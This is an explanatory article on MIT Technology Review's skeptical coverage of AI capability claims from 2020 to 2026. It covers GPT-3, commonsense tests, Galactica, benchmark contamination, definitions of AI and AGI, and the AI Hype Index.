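# MIT Technology Review's Skepticism Toward AI Hype and Capability Claims

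## The magazine and its 2020 verdict on GPT-3

MIT Technology Review is a magazine about new technology and its effects. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) owns it, and MIT alumni founded it in 1899, but its editors work independently of the university. Since 2020 it has repeatedly questioned what AI companies say their systems can do, in news reports, staff essays and opinion pieces by outside writers. Much of this coverage concerns hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence. The coverage begins with a 2020 article on GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI.

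The magazine writes mainly for people who work with technology, invest in it or regulate it. It earns money from subscriptions, advertising and events, including EmTech AI, a conference where people from AI companies speak alongside academics. It therefore benefits from public interest in AI even while it criticizes the hype. Its AI desk is small, and in 2020 the main writers were Karen Hao and Will Douglas Heaven. Heaven, the senior editor for AI, has a doctorate in computer science and had been an editor at New Scientist. He wrote the GPT-3 article, and later the 2024 explainer "What is AI?" and a 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute the exact definition.

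### How GPT-3 works

GPT-3 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software gives the network some text, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to make the real one slightly more probable. After enough of these steps, the network can assign a probability to every possible next fragment of any text. To write, the program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats.

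A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks each fragment. If the network gives fragment *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the program picks it with probability proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. As *T* approaches 0, the program always picks the highest-scoring fragment, so the same opening text, or prompt, gives the same continuation every time. At higher temperatures, it picks less likely fragments more often.

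Much of the 2020 dispute depends on the fact that the program extends a text and answers a question only if an answer is a likely continuation.

GPT-3 differed from GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor, mostly in size, with 175 billion parameters against 1.5 billion. OpenAI's researchers also reported that GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or unscramble words when given only an instruction or a few examples in the prompt, with no further training for the task. A single system that could do all this made some people think of AGI.

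### Heaven's article

*OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* appeared on July 20, 2020, about a week after OpenAI began letting selected outsiders try the model. It is a staff news story that also judges the model, and at least half of it is praise. Heaven called GPT-3 the most powerful language model ever and described what early users had made with it. The artist Mario Klingemann gave it a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and got back a story about Twitter in Jerome's style. The web developer Sharif Shameem described page elements in plain English, including a button that looks like a watermelon, and GPT-3 wrote the code for them. John Carmack, a celebrated games programmer, said the discovery that GPT-3 could sort of write code gave him "a slight shiver".

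Heaven first criticized GPT-3 for still producing sexist and racist output. He then attributed its fluency to "excellent engineering, not genuine smarts". His reasons were that GPT-3 made "ridiculous howlers" that showed a total lack of common sense, and that even its successes read more like cut-and-paste jobs than original writing. The article gives no example of a howler, so readers had to take that claim on trust.

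Heaven then admitted that nobody knew exactly what was going on inside GPT-3. Heaven guessed that it seemed to be good at synthesizing text found elsewhere on the internet, which made it a "vast, eclectic scrapbook" of snippets that it glued together on demand. Heaven hedged this guess with "seems" but had not hedged the denial of intelligence a few lines earlier. If the inner workings were unclear, that denial had to rest on the outputs alone, which were mixed.

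The article ends by discussing how people judge intelligence. "We have a low bar when it comes to spotting intelligence," Heaven wrote, adding that something that looks smart easily fools us. He could cite OpenAI's own chief, Sam Altman, who had just said that the GPT-3 hype was "way too much" and that the model sometimes made very silly mistakes. This part of the argument does not depend on a theory of how GPT-3 works, because people ordinarily treat fluent text as evidence of a mind, and GPT-3 was built to produce it.

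Anyone with access could check some of these claims. If GPT-3 had no common sense at all, it should have answered everyday questions correctly only by luck. If it literally pasted web text together, searches should have found the pieces. Literal pasting was already doubtful in 2020. OpenAI's researchers had given GPT-3 an invented word, "farduddle", with a definition (to do a farduddle is to jump up and down really fast), and it wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing crazy farduddles. It could not have copied that word from a web page. A looser version of the scrapbook idea, that the model recombines patterns rather than passages, is consistent with this example, but it rules out much less because human writers recombine patterns too.

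"Mindless" is different because Heaven offered no measure of mind, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Someone who thinks a mind requires experience or purposes can keep calling a model mindless however well it performs.

The boldest claim, that GPT-3 "won't bring us closer to true intelligence", appears in the subheading. It is a forecast about the whole line of research, and the article never argues for it. The body describes GPT-3 as a huge leap forward with human-made flaws. One can believe that GPT-3 had no intelligence and still think that larger or better-trained models of the same type would make progress toward it, which was OpenAI's bet.

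### The Marcus and Davis tests

A month later the magazine printed the missing examples in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), an opinion piece by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, outside contributors from New York University. Davis was a computer scientist, and Marcus was an emeritus professor who also ran the company Robust.AI and had already published a similar critique of GPT-2. They asked whether GPT-3 was an important step toward AGI and answered, "We doubt it." OpenAI had not given them access despite repeated requests, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts.

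The essay shows six failures, each in a different kind of everyday reasoning. In one, a lawyer with stained trousers wears a bathing suit to court. In another, someone who needs to get a wide table through a doorway saws the door in half.

The first of the six shows the method best. In the prompt, someone pours a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly adds about a teaspoon of grape juice. The drink looks fine, and the person tries sniffing it but can't smell anything because of a bad cold. Being very thirsty, the person drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." Grape juice is harmless, and shops sell the mixture. Marcus and Davis's explanation was that phrases about being unable to smell a drink and then drinking it often precede a death in the texts GPT-3 learned from. In their view, the model learns "correlations between words, and nothing more", whereas a person would have thought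 about what grape juice is.

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) also includes versions of the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. At temperature 0, all three drinkers ended up in hospital, which Marcus and Davis scored as correct. Grape juice, the only harmless ingredient, thus had the deadliest result. That fits their explanation, since the frame of the story seems to have mattered more than the ingredient. It also fits the less damning explanation that GPT-3 was continuing a story about poisoning, since an unnoticed ingredient, a failed sniff and a great thirst are typical of such stories.

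According to the same document, the two authors designed their prompts to be hard. They first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those that got sensible responses, without recording how many. Summers-Stay then ran nearly all the remaining prompts twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7 with some other settings that he preferred. Of 157 runs, the authors scored 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They rightly called these numbers "essentially meaningless", because after that selection the true success rate on ordinary questions could be almost anything above the rate they found.

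The essay's six examples are all failures, though it linked to the full list. The failures were real, but for two of them the list also records a success at the other temperature setting. In one, about a table, the owner has to take it apart at temperature 0.7, which is reasonable. In the other, a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette veers off into the founding of a cremation association in the essay, but at temperature 0 it ends with a cigarette butt stuck in the glass.

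Marcus and Davis anticipated the objection that better prompts would get better answers, and tested it on the juice story. They added a heading explaining that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, and offered two labelled answers. GPT-3 answered "safe". A random guess between two options would be right half the time, so this one success is weak evidence. They replied to the objection that "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. Summers-Stay compared the model to an improvising actor who never breaks character, fakes whatever he does not know, and could not be trusted for medical advice when playing a doctor.

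### Better prompts and later models

Other people with access to GPT-3 got very different results by changing the prompt. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2 and put them to GPT-3 in an imagined conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt described as answering clearly and correctly. GPT-3 answered them all well. According to the post, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had already done the same more thoroughly, with the same outcome. These reruns used the older GPT-2 questions, not the ones in Technology Review, so they do not overturn the essay's examples. But they show that GPT-3 had overcome many of its predecessor's failures, whereas the essay claimed that too little had changed.

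Nonsense questions gave a similar result. GPT-3 was known for answering them as if they made sense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes how Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added a short preamble, with two examples, saying that the AI answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then began to flag the nonsense. Cammarata explained that the model completes the text with what the AI in it would do, whether or not that is right.

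Branwen concluded from such cases that a success shows the knowledge is somewhere in the model, while a failure may only show a bad prompt. GPT-3 got some sums wrong, for instance, but got them right once Branwen wrote the numbers with commas and adjusted the sampling settings. This rule is sound as far as it goes, but only a tester who already knows the answer can keep rewording the prompt until the model gets it right. Branwen was also partly arguing about a different question from Marcus and Davis. One clean success is strong evidence that predicting text can produce common sense at all. But whether to trust the program depends on how often it fails under ordinary wording, and on that question Marcus and Davis were right about the GPT-3 of 2020.

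In *My Bet*, a June 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander (2022) gave the magazine's six prompts to an improved version of GPT-3. Four of its answers passed: the drinker took a sip to see whether grape juice ruined the taste, the table's legs were removed, the clothes were at the dry cleaner's, and cigarette ash made the lemonade bitter. The lawyer still wore the bathing suit but acknowledged that it was not normal court attire, for which Alexander gave half a point. The prompt about a present for a boy who already has a top still failed, leaving a score of 4.5 out of 6. Alexander saw a cycle in which critics list things a model cannot do, a bigger model does them, and the critics find harder ones.

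Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had retested only failures and so "could only detect improvement, not deterioration". The objection is strong because the 2020 model had passed at least two of those six prompts at its other setting, so some of the gain would have appeared without a new model. Davis and Marcus reran their whole list, now 80 examples, on the new version. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, for a success rate of 50 percent, up from 45 percent in 2020. Some answers had got worse. On a problem that starts with six frogs on a log, removes two and adds three, GPT-3 gave the correct answer of seven in 2020 but gave five in 2022.

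The small gain partly reflects strict marking. One answer sensibly suggested that a diner without a spoon ask the waiter for one, but it was marked wrong because it then offered a fork or a straw for the soup as a fallback. The authors wrote that the new version was much less prone to bizarre answers and that its errors were subtler. They had also warned in 2020 against using this collection to measure progress, for good reasons that still applied two years later.

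Another doubt was whether OpenAI had simply patched the published failures. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, raised it after a question that had once produced rambling nonsense began to get the same sensible reply every time. Alexander had checked for this with the older GPT-2 prompts by pairing each with a similar one of his own, and found no sign of it. The issue became less pressing with GPT-4, which got 15 of Marcus's problems right where GPT-3 had failed, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023). Current models, several generations further on, routinely answer questions of this kind, so tests about spilled juice and wide tables no longer distinguish between them.

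### Whether correct answers show understanding

Marcus accepted part of this early. In a passage that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. The problem, as the 2020 essay described it, was that the model had no grasp of how words relate to the world. Alexander did not claim to have refuted this. He drew a comparison with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' sentences back into questions. An improved ELIZA might stop saying hello in the middle of a conversation, and a critic could still fairly say it had no real intelligence.

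So a model's failures on a list of questions, and later models' success on the same list, are both weak evidence about whether a permanent limit exists. Published questions also end up in the text on which later models train, and a model can then answer a famous prompt correctly because it has seen the prompt discussed. New questions avoid this problem and can test much of what people ordinarily mean by understanding. A student who can apply an idea to unfamiliar problems has understood it in this practical sense. By that standard, GPT-3 understood some things unreliably, and current models understand a great deal more.

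Others use "understanding" to mean something that no set of answers could establish. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers are so good that people outside think he speaks the language. Searle held that neither the man nor the program he follows understands Chinese. The best-known reply is that the whole system of man and rulebook might understand it, even though the man does not. Better answers would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already assume that the answers are perfect.

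In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, the psychologist Steven Pinker granted that GPT-3 was awesome at extrapolating text and that it had refuted his own intuitions about such networks. But he argued that the main job of human language is to express and perceive intentions, and that GPT-3 had no way to do either. He thought this was why nobody used it to answer email or write a legal brief. People now use LLMs for both, so whatever the models still lack was not what kept them from this work. A defender of Pinker can answer that the user supplies the intention and the model supplies only the words.

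Heaven's scrapbook metaphor and the essay's "correlations between words" are claims about how GPT-3 works, and they need another kind of evidence. Two programs can give the same answer about grape juice, one by retrieving a familiar phrase and the other by working from stored facts about drinks and poisons. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the questions systematically or examine what the network computes on the way to its answer. Marcus and Davis could not run the model themselves in 2020.

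## Test scores, definitions and the AI Hype Index, 2021 to 2024

After the GPT-3 article, the magazine paid more attention to how companies and researchers support their claims about AI. An early case was Galactica, an LLM for scientists that Meta opened to the public on November 15, 2022 and took offline three days later.

### Galactica

Meta had trained Galactica on 48 million scientific articles, websites, textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopedias. The company told researchers and students that the model could summarize papers, solve math problems, write wiki articles and scientific code, and annotate molecules. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, tweeted that anyone could type in a text and get a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

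Heaven covered the withdrawal in MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta's latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022). Users had found that Galactica made up papers, sometimes attributing them to real scientists, and that it wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about protein complexes. Heaven pointed out that false statements about unfamiliar subjects are harder to spot than space bears. Michael Black of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems tweeted that the output was wrong or biased every time but "sounded right and authoritative". The astrophysicist Miles Cranmer was more positive but also advised people never to trust the output or keep it word for word.

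These errors follow from how an LLM works. Galactica produced probable text, and a reference with a plausible title, a real author and a suitable year is very probable whether or not the paper exists.

The article is a news report with a lot of opinion. Heaven accused Meta of hubris and called Galactica a "mindless bot", repeating the adjective from 2020. But the main criticism no longer depended on what a mind is. LeCun had promised relevant references, and anyone could look them up and find that some were fake. The examples shared online do not give an error rate, since people share the worst ones, but even a modest rate of invented sources is a serious fault in a tool for writing scientific papers.

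Heaven also made a broader claim. Meta's researchers had written that language models can "potentially store, combine and reason about" information. Heaven read "potentially" as an admission that the models could not yet do all of this, and added that they might never be able to. One bad demo is little evidence that they never will. Meta withdrew the Galactica demo two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Heaven was right that Galactica made things up. ChatGPT did too, but millions of people used it anyway, including as a source of information.

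### How a high test score can mislead

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it listed many exams the model had passed, including the US bar exam. That August, Heaven (2023) reported in *Large language models aren't people* that some researchers questioned what such results meant.

One reason for doubt is that the questions, like Marcus's published prompts, may be in the training data. Old exam papers are all over the internet, often with the answers, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how a model would do on a new paper.

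The article's best example comes from Horace He, a machine-learning engineer who gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4, whose training text ended in 2021, solved all 10 problems posted before 2021 and none of the 10 posted after 2021. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap. If GPT-4 had the same probability *p* of solving every problem, the chance of this exact result would be *p*<sup>10</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, or at most about one in a million. The newer problems could have been harder, but memorized answers are the more obvious explanation. The test was small and does not show that GPT-4 would fail on every new problem.

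OpenAI said it had checked for exam text in the training data, and that for a medical exam it had used questions from behind a paywall. Heaven answered that the model could still have seen very similar questions. Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), avoided the problem by inventing new questions. Webb started from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a part of many IQ tests in which people find the pattern in a series of shapes, and turned the shapes, colors and positions into numbers. GPT-3 did better than a group of undergraduates on some of Webb's tests. This is good evidence that GPT-3 could do more than reproduce its training data, and Heaven opened the article with Webb's results.

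Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the study well done but objected that using numbers removes the visual part of the puzzle, which makes it easier for a program. GPT-4 did worse than people on Mitchell's own test of analogies. Webb had also found that GPT-3 mostly proposed elaborate nonsense when given a story about a genie moving jewels between bottles and then asked how to move gumballs between two bowls with a cardboard tube and other objects. Webb's university nevertheless announced the study under the headline *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, which generalized from certain puzzles to reasoning as a whole. Webb's warning about "major limitations" appeared further down.

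A second reason for doubt applies even if every question is new. An exam tests a small part of what a lawyer does. Examiners can infer the rest because people who know enough to pass tend to have other abilities that the job needs. Nobody had shown that the same was true of LLMs. The University of Sydney (2026) has since published a strong version of this argument, which goes too far in claiming that the bar exam measures "only performance on the test itself" when an AI takes it. A program that answers new legal questions correctly is useful to people with legal questions, even if it cannot calm a nervous client. Law firms can find out whether a high score predicts good legal work by checking the work.

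Heaven also described a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave GPT-3 a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3 correctly completed sentences about what was in the bag (popcorn) and what Sam believed was in it (chocolate). Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard University, then changed the story so that the bag was transparent, or so that Sam could not read. Sam would no longer be fooled, but GPT-3's answers often did not reflect this. A child who understood the original story would be expected to handle such changes. They are a good check because the story still resembles the famous test but has a different correct answer.

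Some of the researchers proposed better methods. Lucy Cheke, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, wanted controlled experiments that rule out explanations one by one, like those on rats in mazes. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind was adapting methods for studying infants, which test whether a baby understands hindering as well as helping. Both methods are slow, and Ullman complained that by the time researchers have shown that a system lacks an ability, someone is already claiming that a new system has it.

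Concern about benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare AI systems, is now common well beyond the magazine. In *Smart enough to do math, dumb enough to fail*, a report from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), the researcher Koyejo calls most existing benchmarks flawed or too crude for today's models.

One reader drew a different lesson from Heaven's article. In *Letter to Editor* (2023), posted on LessWrong, the reader asked when people should start worrying about AI, and which tricks would be a cause for concern if LLMs learned them. Coding, Go and art had all once been on lists of such tricks. The reader accepted that the models lacked basic human abilities and that nobody knew what went on inside them, but added that the models were improving and that nobody was good at predicting when new abilities would appear. The objection is fair, because if test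 scores are hard to interpret, models may be better or worse than they look, and Heaven's article was mostly about the possibility that they are worse. In March 2024 the same reader praised a later article by Heaven for explaining how little anyone understood about the abilities of LLMs.

### "What is AI?"

Heaven examined the term "AI" in *What is AI?* (July 2024), a long staff essay that combines interviews, history and personal opinion. Its working definition is that AI is a catchall term for technologies that make computers do things people are thought to need intelligence for, such as recognizing faces, driving cars or writing sentences. Under this definition, a program can be AI without being intelligent. The definition also shifts as people change their minds about which tasks need intelligence. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, recalled a running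 joke from college that AI is anything computers can't do yet.

Heaven reported that none of the leading researchers could give a straight answer about what they were building. The main reason is that they don't agree on what intelligence is or how to recognize it. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that if a questioner cannot tell a computer's typed answers from a person's, we may as well say that the computer thinks. The philosopher Ned Block responded in 1981 by imagining a machine that looks up a stored answer to every possible question. He argued that it would pass Turing's test despite having "the intelligence of a toaster". If Block is right, we have to know how a machine produces its answers to judge whether it is intelligent, and nobody fully knows this for LLMs. The companies also kept their training data secret, so outsiders could not tell which answers a model might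 have memorized.

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a funding application, and some colleagues hated it. Claude Shannon, who signed the same application, preferred "automata studies". Heaven saw the choice as early marketing, since the grander name attracted attention and money.

The people Heaven interviewed fall roughly into believers, critics and people waiting for better evidence. The main believer is Sébastien Bubeck, then a vice president at Microsoft Research, who had expected reasoning to be an obstacle for LLMs. An early version of GPT-4 changed his mind. It solved school math problems that earlier models had failed to solve, wrote a proof in verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and added a horn to a cartoon unicorn by editing the code that drew it. Bubeck argued that GPT-4 had to work out what the code depicted to put the horn in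 the right place. His team published these results in a paper and described them in its title as "sparks" of AGI.

Critics replied that Microsoft sold products based on GPT-4 and that outsiders could not repeat the tests because the public version was different. One group got a passable unicorn from the public version using another programming language, but could not get it to rotate the picture by 90 degrees. Others found online forums about drawing animals in the language Bubeck had used. Bubeck answered that the team had searched the internet for each of its questions. A search can rule out exact copies but not all similar drawings, so the tests had the same problem as the Codeforces questions, except that no date separated old questions from new ones. The team had conceded that its approach was not rigorous.

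Bender holds nearly the opposite view. Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text learns the form of language but not its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages two stranded people send each other. It can impersonate one of them for a while, but when the other asks it to build a coconut catapult or calls for help during a bear attack, it has no idea what the words refer to. One weakness of the comparison is that the octopus has seen only two people's messages, while an LLM has read many descriptions of catapults and bears and may therefore give good advice in a situation that is new to it. Bender could still say that the advice means nothing to the model, but then the catapult request would no longer test whether a model understands language.

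Gary Marcus is also one of the critics, but he disagrees with Bender about the goal of AGI. He expects AGI, perhaps this century, after "a breakthrough or two or four", but thinks neural networks alone won't produce it because brains start with built-in structure.

Ellie Pavlick of Brown University and Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic wanted to look inside the models before deciding. Pavlick's team found that one LLM used the same internal encoding to get from France to Paris as from Poland to Warsaw. Pavlick called this "literally a lookup table", but the model had learned it from text rather than having it written by a programmer, as in Block's machine. Anthropic had found patterns of activity in its model Claude 3 associated with abstract ideas such as deception and bias, though Olah admitted that the researchers did not know what the model did with them. Heaven's 2020 description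 of GPT-3 as a scrapbook had lacked this kind of evidence. Olah thought the evidence was hard to reconcile with the extreme view of LLMs as "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a paper by Bender and others for systems that string words together by probability, without meaning.

Heaven thought the quarrel was also political. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build AGI grew out of a group of overlapping utopian beliefs about technology, several of which they link to the eugenics movement. Heaven took this seriously but noted that few people would accept all of these beliefs in their extreme form.

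Heaven concluded that AI is "an idea, a vision, a kind of wish fulfillment", and that it is neither humanlike nor one thing. Heaven repeated a line from 2020, that the greatest trick AI ever pulled was convincing the world it exists. Taken literally, this contradicts the working definition, since programs that recognize faces exist. The line makes sense only if "AI" means a machine with a mind, so Heaven used the word in two senses in the same essay.

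Bender (2026) has since argued that the single label is itself part of the sales pitch, because it makes separate systems that fold proteins, play chess and answer questions seem like one thing that can learn anything. That is a good point about protein folding and chatbots, but it applies less well within LLMs, because a single model now translates, writes code and answers legal questions.

### The AI Hype Index

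In late 2024, MIT Technology Review launched the AI Hype Index, a recurring feature that rates recent AI news at a glance. In the December edition, *The AI Hype Index* (2024), the editors wrote that separating "AI reality from hyped-up fiction" isn't always easy, and promised a simple summary of everything readers need to know about the industry. They gave no rule for deciding where an item belongs.

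That edition looked back on a year in which more than 70 countries held elections. The editors judged that the elections had been largely free of major campaigns using deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). People instead saw AI "slop", such as pictures of a muscular Donald Trump. The editors were correcting a fear about AI rather than a company's boast. They also mentioned worries that LLM development was slowing, and remarked that nobody would guess it from the steady stream of new products. But companies can release many products based on models that are hardly improving, so the number of launches was poor evidence either way.

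The July 29, 2026 edition was titled "Unsexy AI". According to a short summary by AInauten News, *The AI Hype Index* (2026), it covered two strikingly dexterous household robots from 1X, which appeared shortly after leading economists warned in an open letter about job losses from AI. AInauten News took the title to mean that unspectacular uses of AI were making more progress than the big demonstrations. It added that such a ranking is editorial judgment, not measurement, and that a launch video shows little about how reliable a robot is in a real kitchen.

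To measure hype, the editors would have to state a specific claim, set out the evidence and estimate the gap between them in a way others could repeat. For the robots, the claim might be that one can load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar home nine times out of ten. The economists' letter is a forecast about jobs and needs different evidence, which may take years to arrive. A feature that covers both shows readers which stories the editors noticed that month and how seriously they took them. A run of editions is therefore a useful record of editorial opinion, but it can't show whether hype in general is rising or falling, because the editors choose new items each time.

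Morris (2026), in *VET*, tries to be more systematic by sorting public statements about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory, or roughly whether AI is good or bad, how well it works and where it is heading. A single scale from hype to reality cannot represent the view that AI works very well and is terrible for society. Morris's categories do not show which statements are true.

### Objections to the magazine's approach

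In 2023 Bender complained that the magazine had given a platform to a remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, about ChatGPT being conscious. The complaint fits a wider pattern described in *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (Nielsen, 2024), which found that industry sources tend to lead AI news and that reporters often take their claims at face value. Remarks about consciousness are especially hard to check. Reporters could look up Galactica's references, but they have no accepted test for consciousness, so such a remark persuades in large part because of the speaker's position at OpenAI.

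Sutskever's remark was worth printing because he was helping to decide what OpenAI built, and readers have an interest in knowing what such people believe. But it needed to come with a clear statement of how little evidence supports it. Heaven's 2024 essay came closer to this standard, since it set out Bender's argument at length beside those of people in the industry. In 2026 the magazine also ran an opinion piece by Gebru and Bender.

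A more basic objection is that checking claims is the wrong response to hype. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that hype does harm mainly by helping the AI industry gather money and power, spread its products quickly and keep the public from having a say. They therefore think better public understanding of AI is not enough, and recommend undermining the standing of the people who spread hype and organizing to push AI in other directions. Their abstract does not mention MIT Technology Review, but the argument seems to apply to the Hype Index and the later series *Hype Correction*, because both try to give readers more accurate expectations.

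Other publications have made similar arguments. Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) recalls that when Politico asked Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, to name the most overhyped technology trend, she sidestepped the question. Liberal Currents' *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* argues that the problem is who and what AI is useful for.

The argument is strongest where the claims are true. A company that accurately describes a very capable model can attract just as much money and influence as one that exaggerates, and a fact-checker would have nothing to correct. But many decisions about AI depend on whether it works. A hospital or school considering an AI product needs to know its error rate, whatever it thinks of the company. Fact-checking can also weaken a company's position, as when scientists posted Galactica's false output and Meta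 took the demo down within days. Meta still offered the model to researchers, though, and companies kept racing to build larger ones.

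## AGI as a conspiracy theory and the Hype Correction series, 2025

By late 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were publicly promising that AGI would transform the world. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) compared their belief to a conspiracy theory. MIT Technology Review ran the first-person staff essay on October 30 as part of a series on conspiracy thinking. It is more openly opinionated than Heaven's earlier work. About six weeks later, the magazine published *Hype Correction*, a set of articles on what AI could and could not yet do.

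### How the idea of AGI spread

Heaven traced the term AGI to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose start-up Webmind had tried to train a "digital baby brain" on the early internet and gone bust. In 2007 Goertzel published a book about machines that could do many of the things people do. He needed a name to set them apart from the AI of the time, which mostly recommended films and books. Shane Legg, a former Webmind employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Legg later told Heaven that he had no especially clear definition in mind and was thinking more of a field of study than a thing to build.

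Most serious researchers then considered the idea of AGI a joke. Goertzel credited its rise partly to an annual conference he helped set up in 2008, which drew more students every year, and partly to Legg, who took the term to DeepMind, which he cofounded in 2010. Investment also helped. Goertzel did some work for the investor Peter Thiel and tried to "drum AGI into his head". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AGI would almost certainly be a catastrophe, was warning Thiel about it at the same time. Yudkowsky reportedly introduced Thiel to DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became one of its first big investors. In 2015 Thiel and Elon Musk helped start OpenAI to build AGI and make it safe. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else".

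This history explains how a fringe idea reached people who could fund it. But many new fields have grown through conferences, students and a few rich backers, so the history alone gives little reason to compare AGI with a conspiracy theory.

### What AGI shares with conspiracy theories

Heaven bases the comparison on three features: a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a hidden truth that believers must uncover, and a hope of salvation.

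As an example of flexibility, Heaven pointed to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It disappointed many enthusiasts, who then moved their AGI forecasts later. Heaven compared this to Jeremy Cohen's study of a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, the others concluded that they must have done something wrong. The Arizona group kept its belief by explaining the deaths away, whereas people who expected AGI later after a weak model had changed their estimate in the direction the evidence pointed. One disappointing product was not enough reason for them to conclude that AGI would never arrive.

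Some believers talk as if they know a hidden truth. Heaven described *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page manifesto by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, as dividing people into those who see what is coming and those who don't. That describes its tone fairly, although the manifesto also argues from trends in computing power that outsiders can check. The theme of salvation appears in predictions by Hassabis, who has spoken of a time when "we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", and Altman, who has spoken of massively increased abundance. Many of the same people warn that AI could kill everyone.

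Heaven conceded that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy and that the analogy isn't perfect, and praised the "jaw-dropping results" of researchers who believe in it. But the analogy is weaker than Heaven allowed. A conspiracy theory is normally a claim that a group is secretly behind some event, whereas AGI companies announce their goal, raise money for it, and make a prediction about technology. The essay describes how people hold the belief better than it classifies the belief itself.

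### Whether anyone can debunk AGI

"It's impossible to debunk a shape-shifting idea like AGI," Heaven wrote. Goertzel, on the other side of the debate, made a similar point when he doubted that LLMs could become AGI but added that nobody can prove they won't. Both are right if the prediction is only that AGI will arrive some day, because no observation can contradict a forecast without a deadline. The prediction becomes testable once someone sets a date and defines what would count as AGI.

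*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had tried to supply the second part that same month. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The definition draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built by analyzing which test results tend to rise and fall together. It covers ten areas, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and several kinds of memory. Each is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a system needs all 100 to qualify. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. The coauthors include Gary Marcus and several people who worry a great deal about AGI, so at least some critics and believers can agree on a test.

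Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to the equal weights. A system that was perfect in nine areas but could not remember anything new would score 90, which sounds close to AGI. It still would not qualify, because the threshold is 100, so the objection counts against using the score to measure how close a system is to AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for fixing the ten areas in advance, which prevents a system from qualifying on its best areas alone, but criticizes it for not specifying whether performing well when prompted is enough.

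Predictions of AGI include dates more often than definitions. Nathan Benaich, an investor whom Heaven quotes in *Hype Correction*, ended the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about whether anyone will be able to grade that prediction, Lee (2026) points out that it comes with no definition, which is the slipperiness Heaven complained about. The forecasting panel LEAP defines AGI as outperforming top-tenth experts on 90 percent of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost, and its median date is 2050. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 may therefore be a disagreement about what AGI means.

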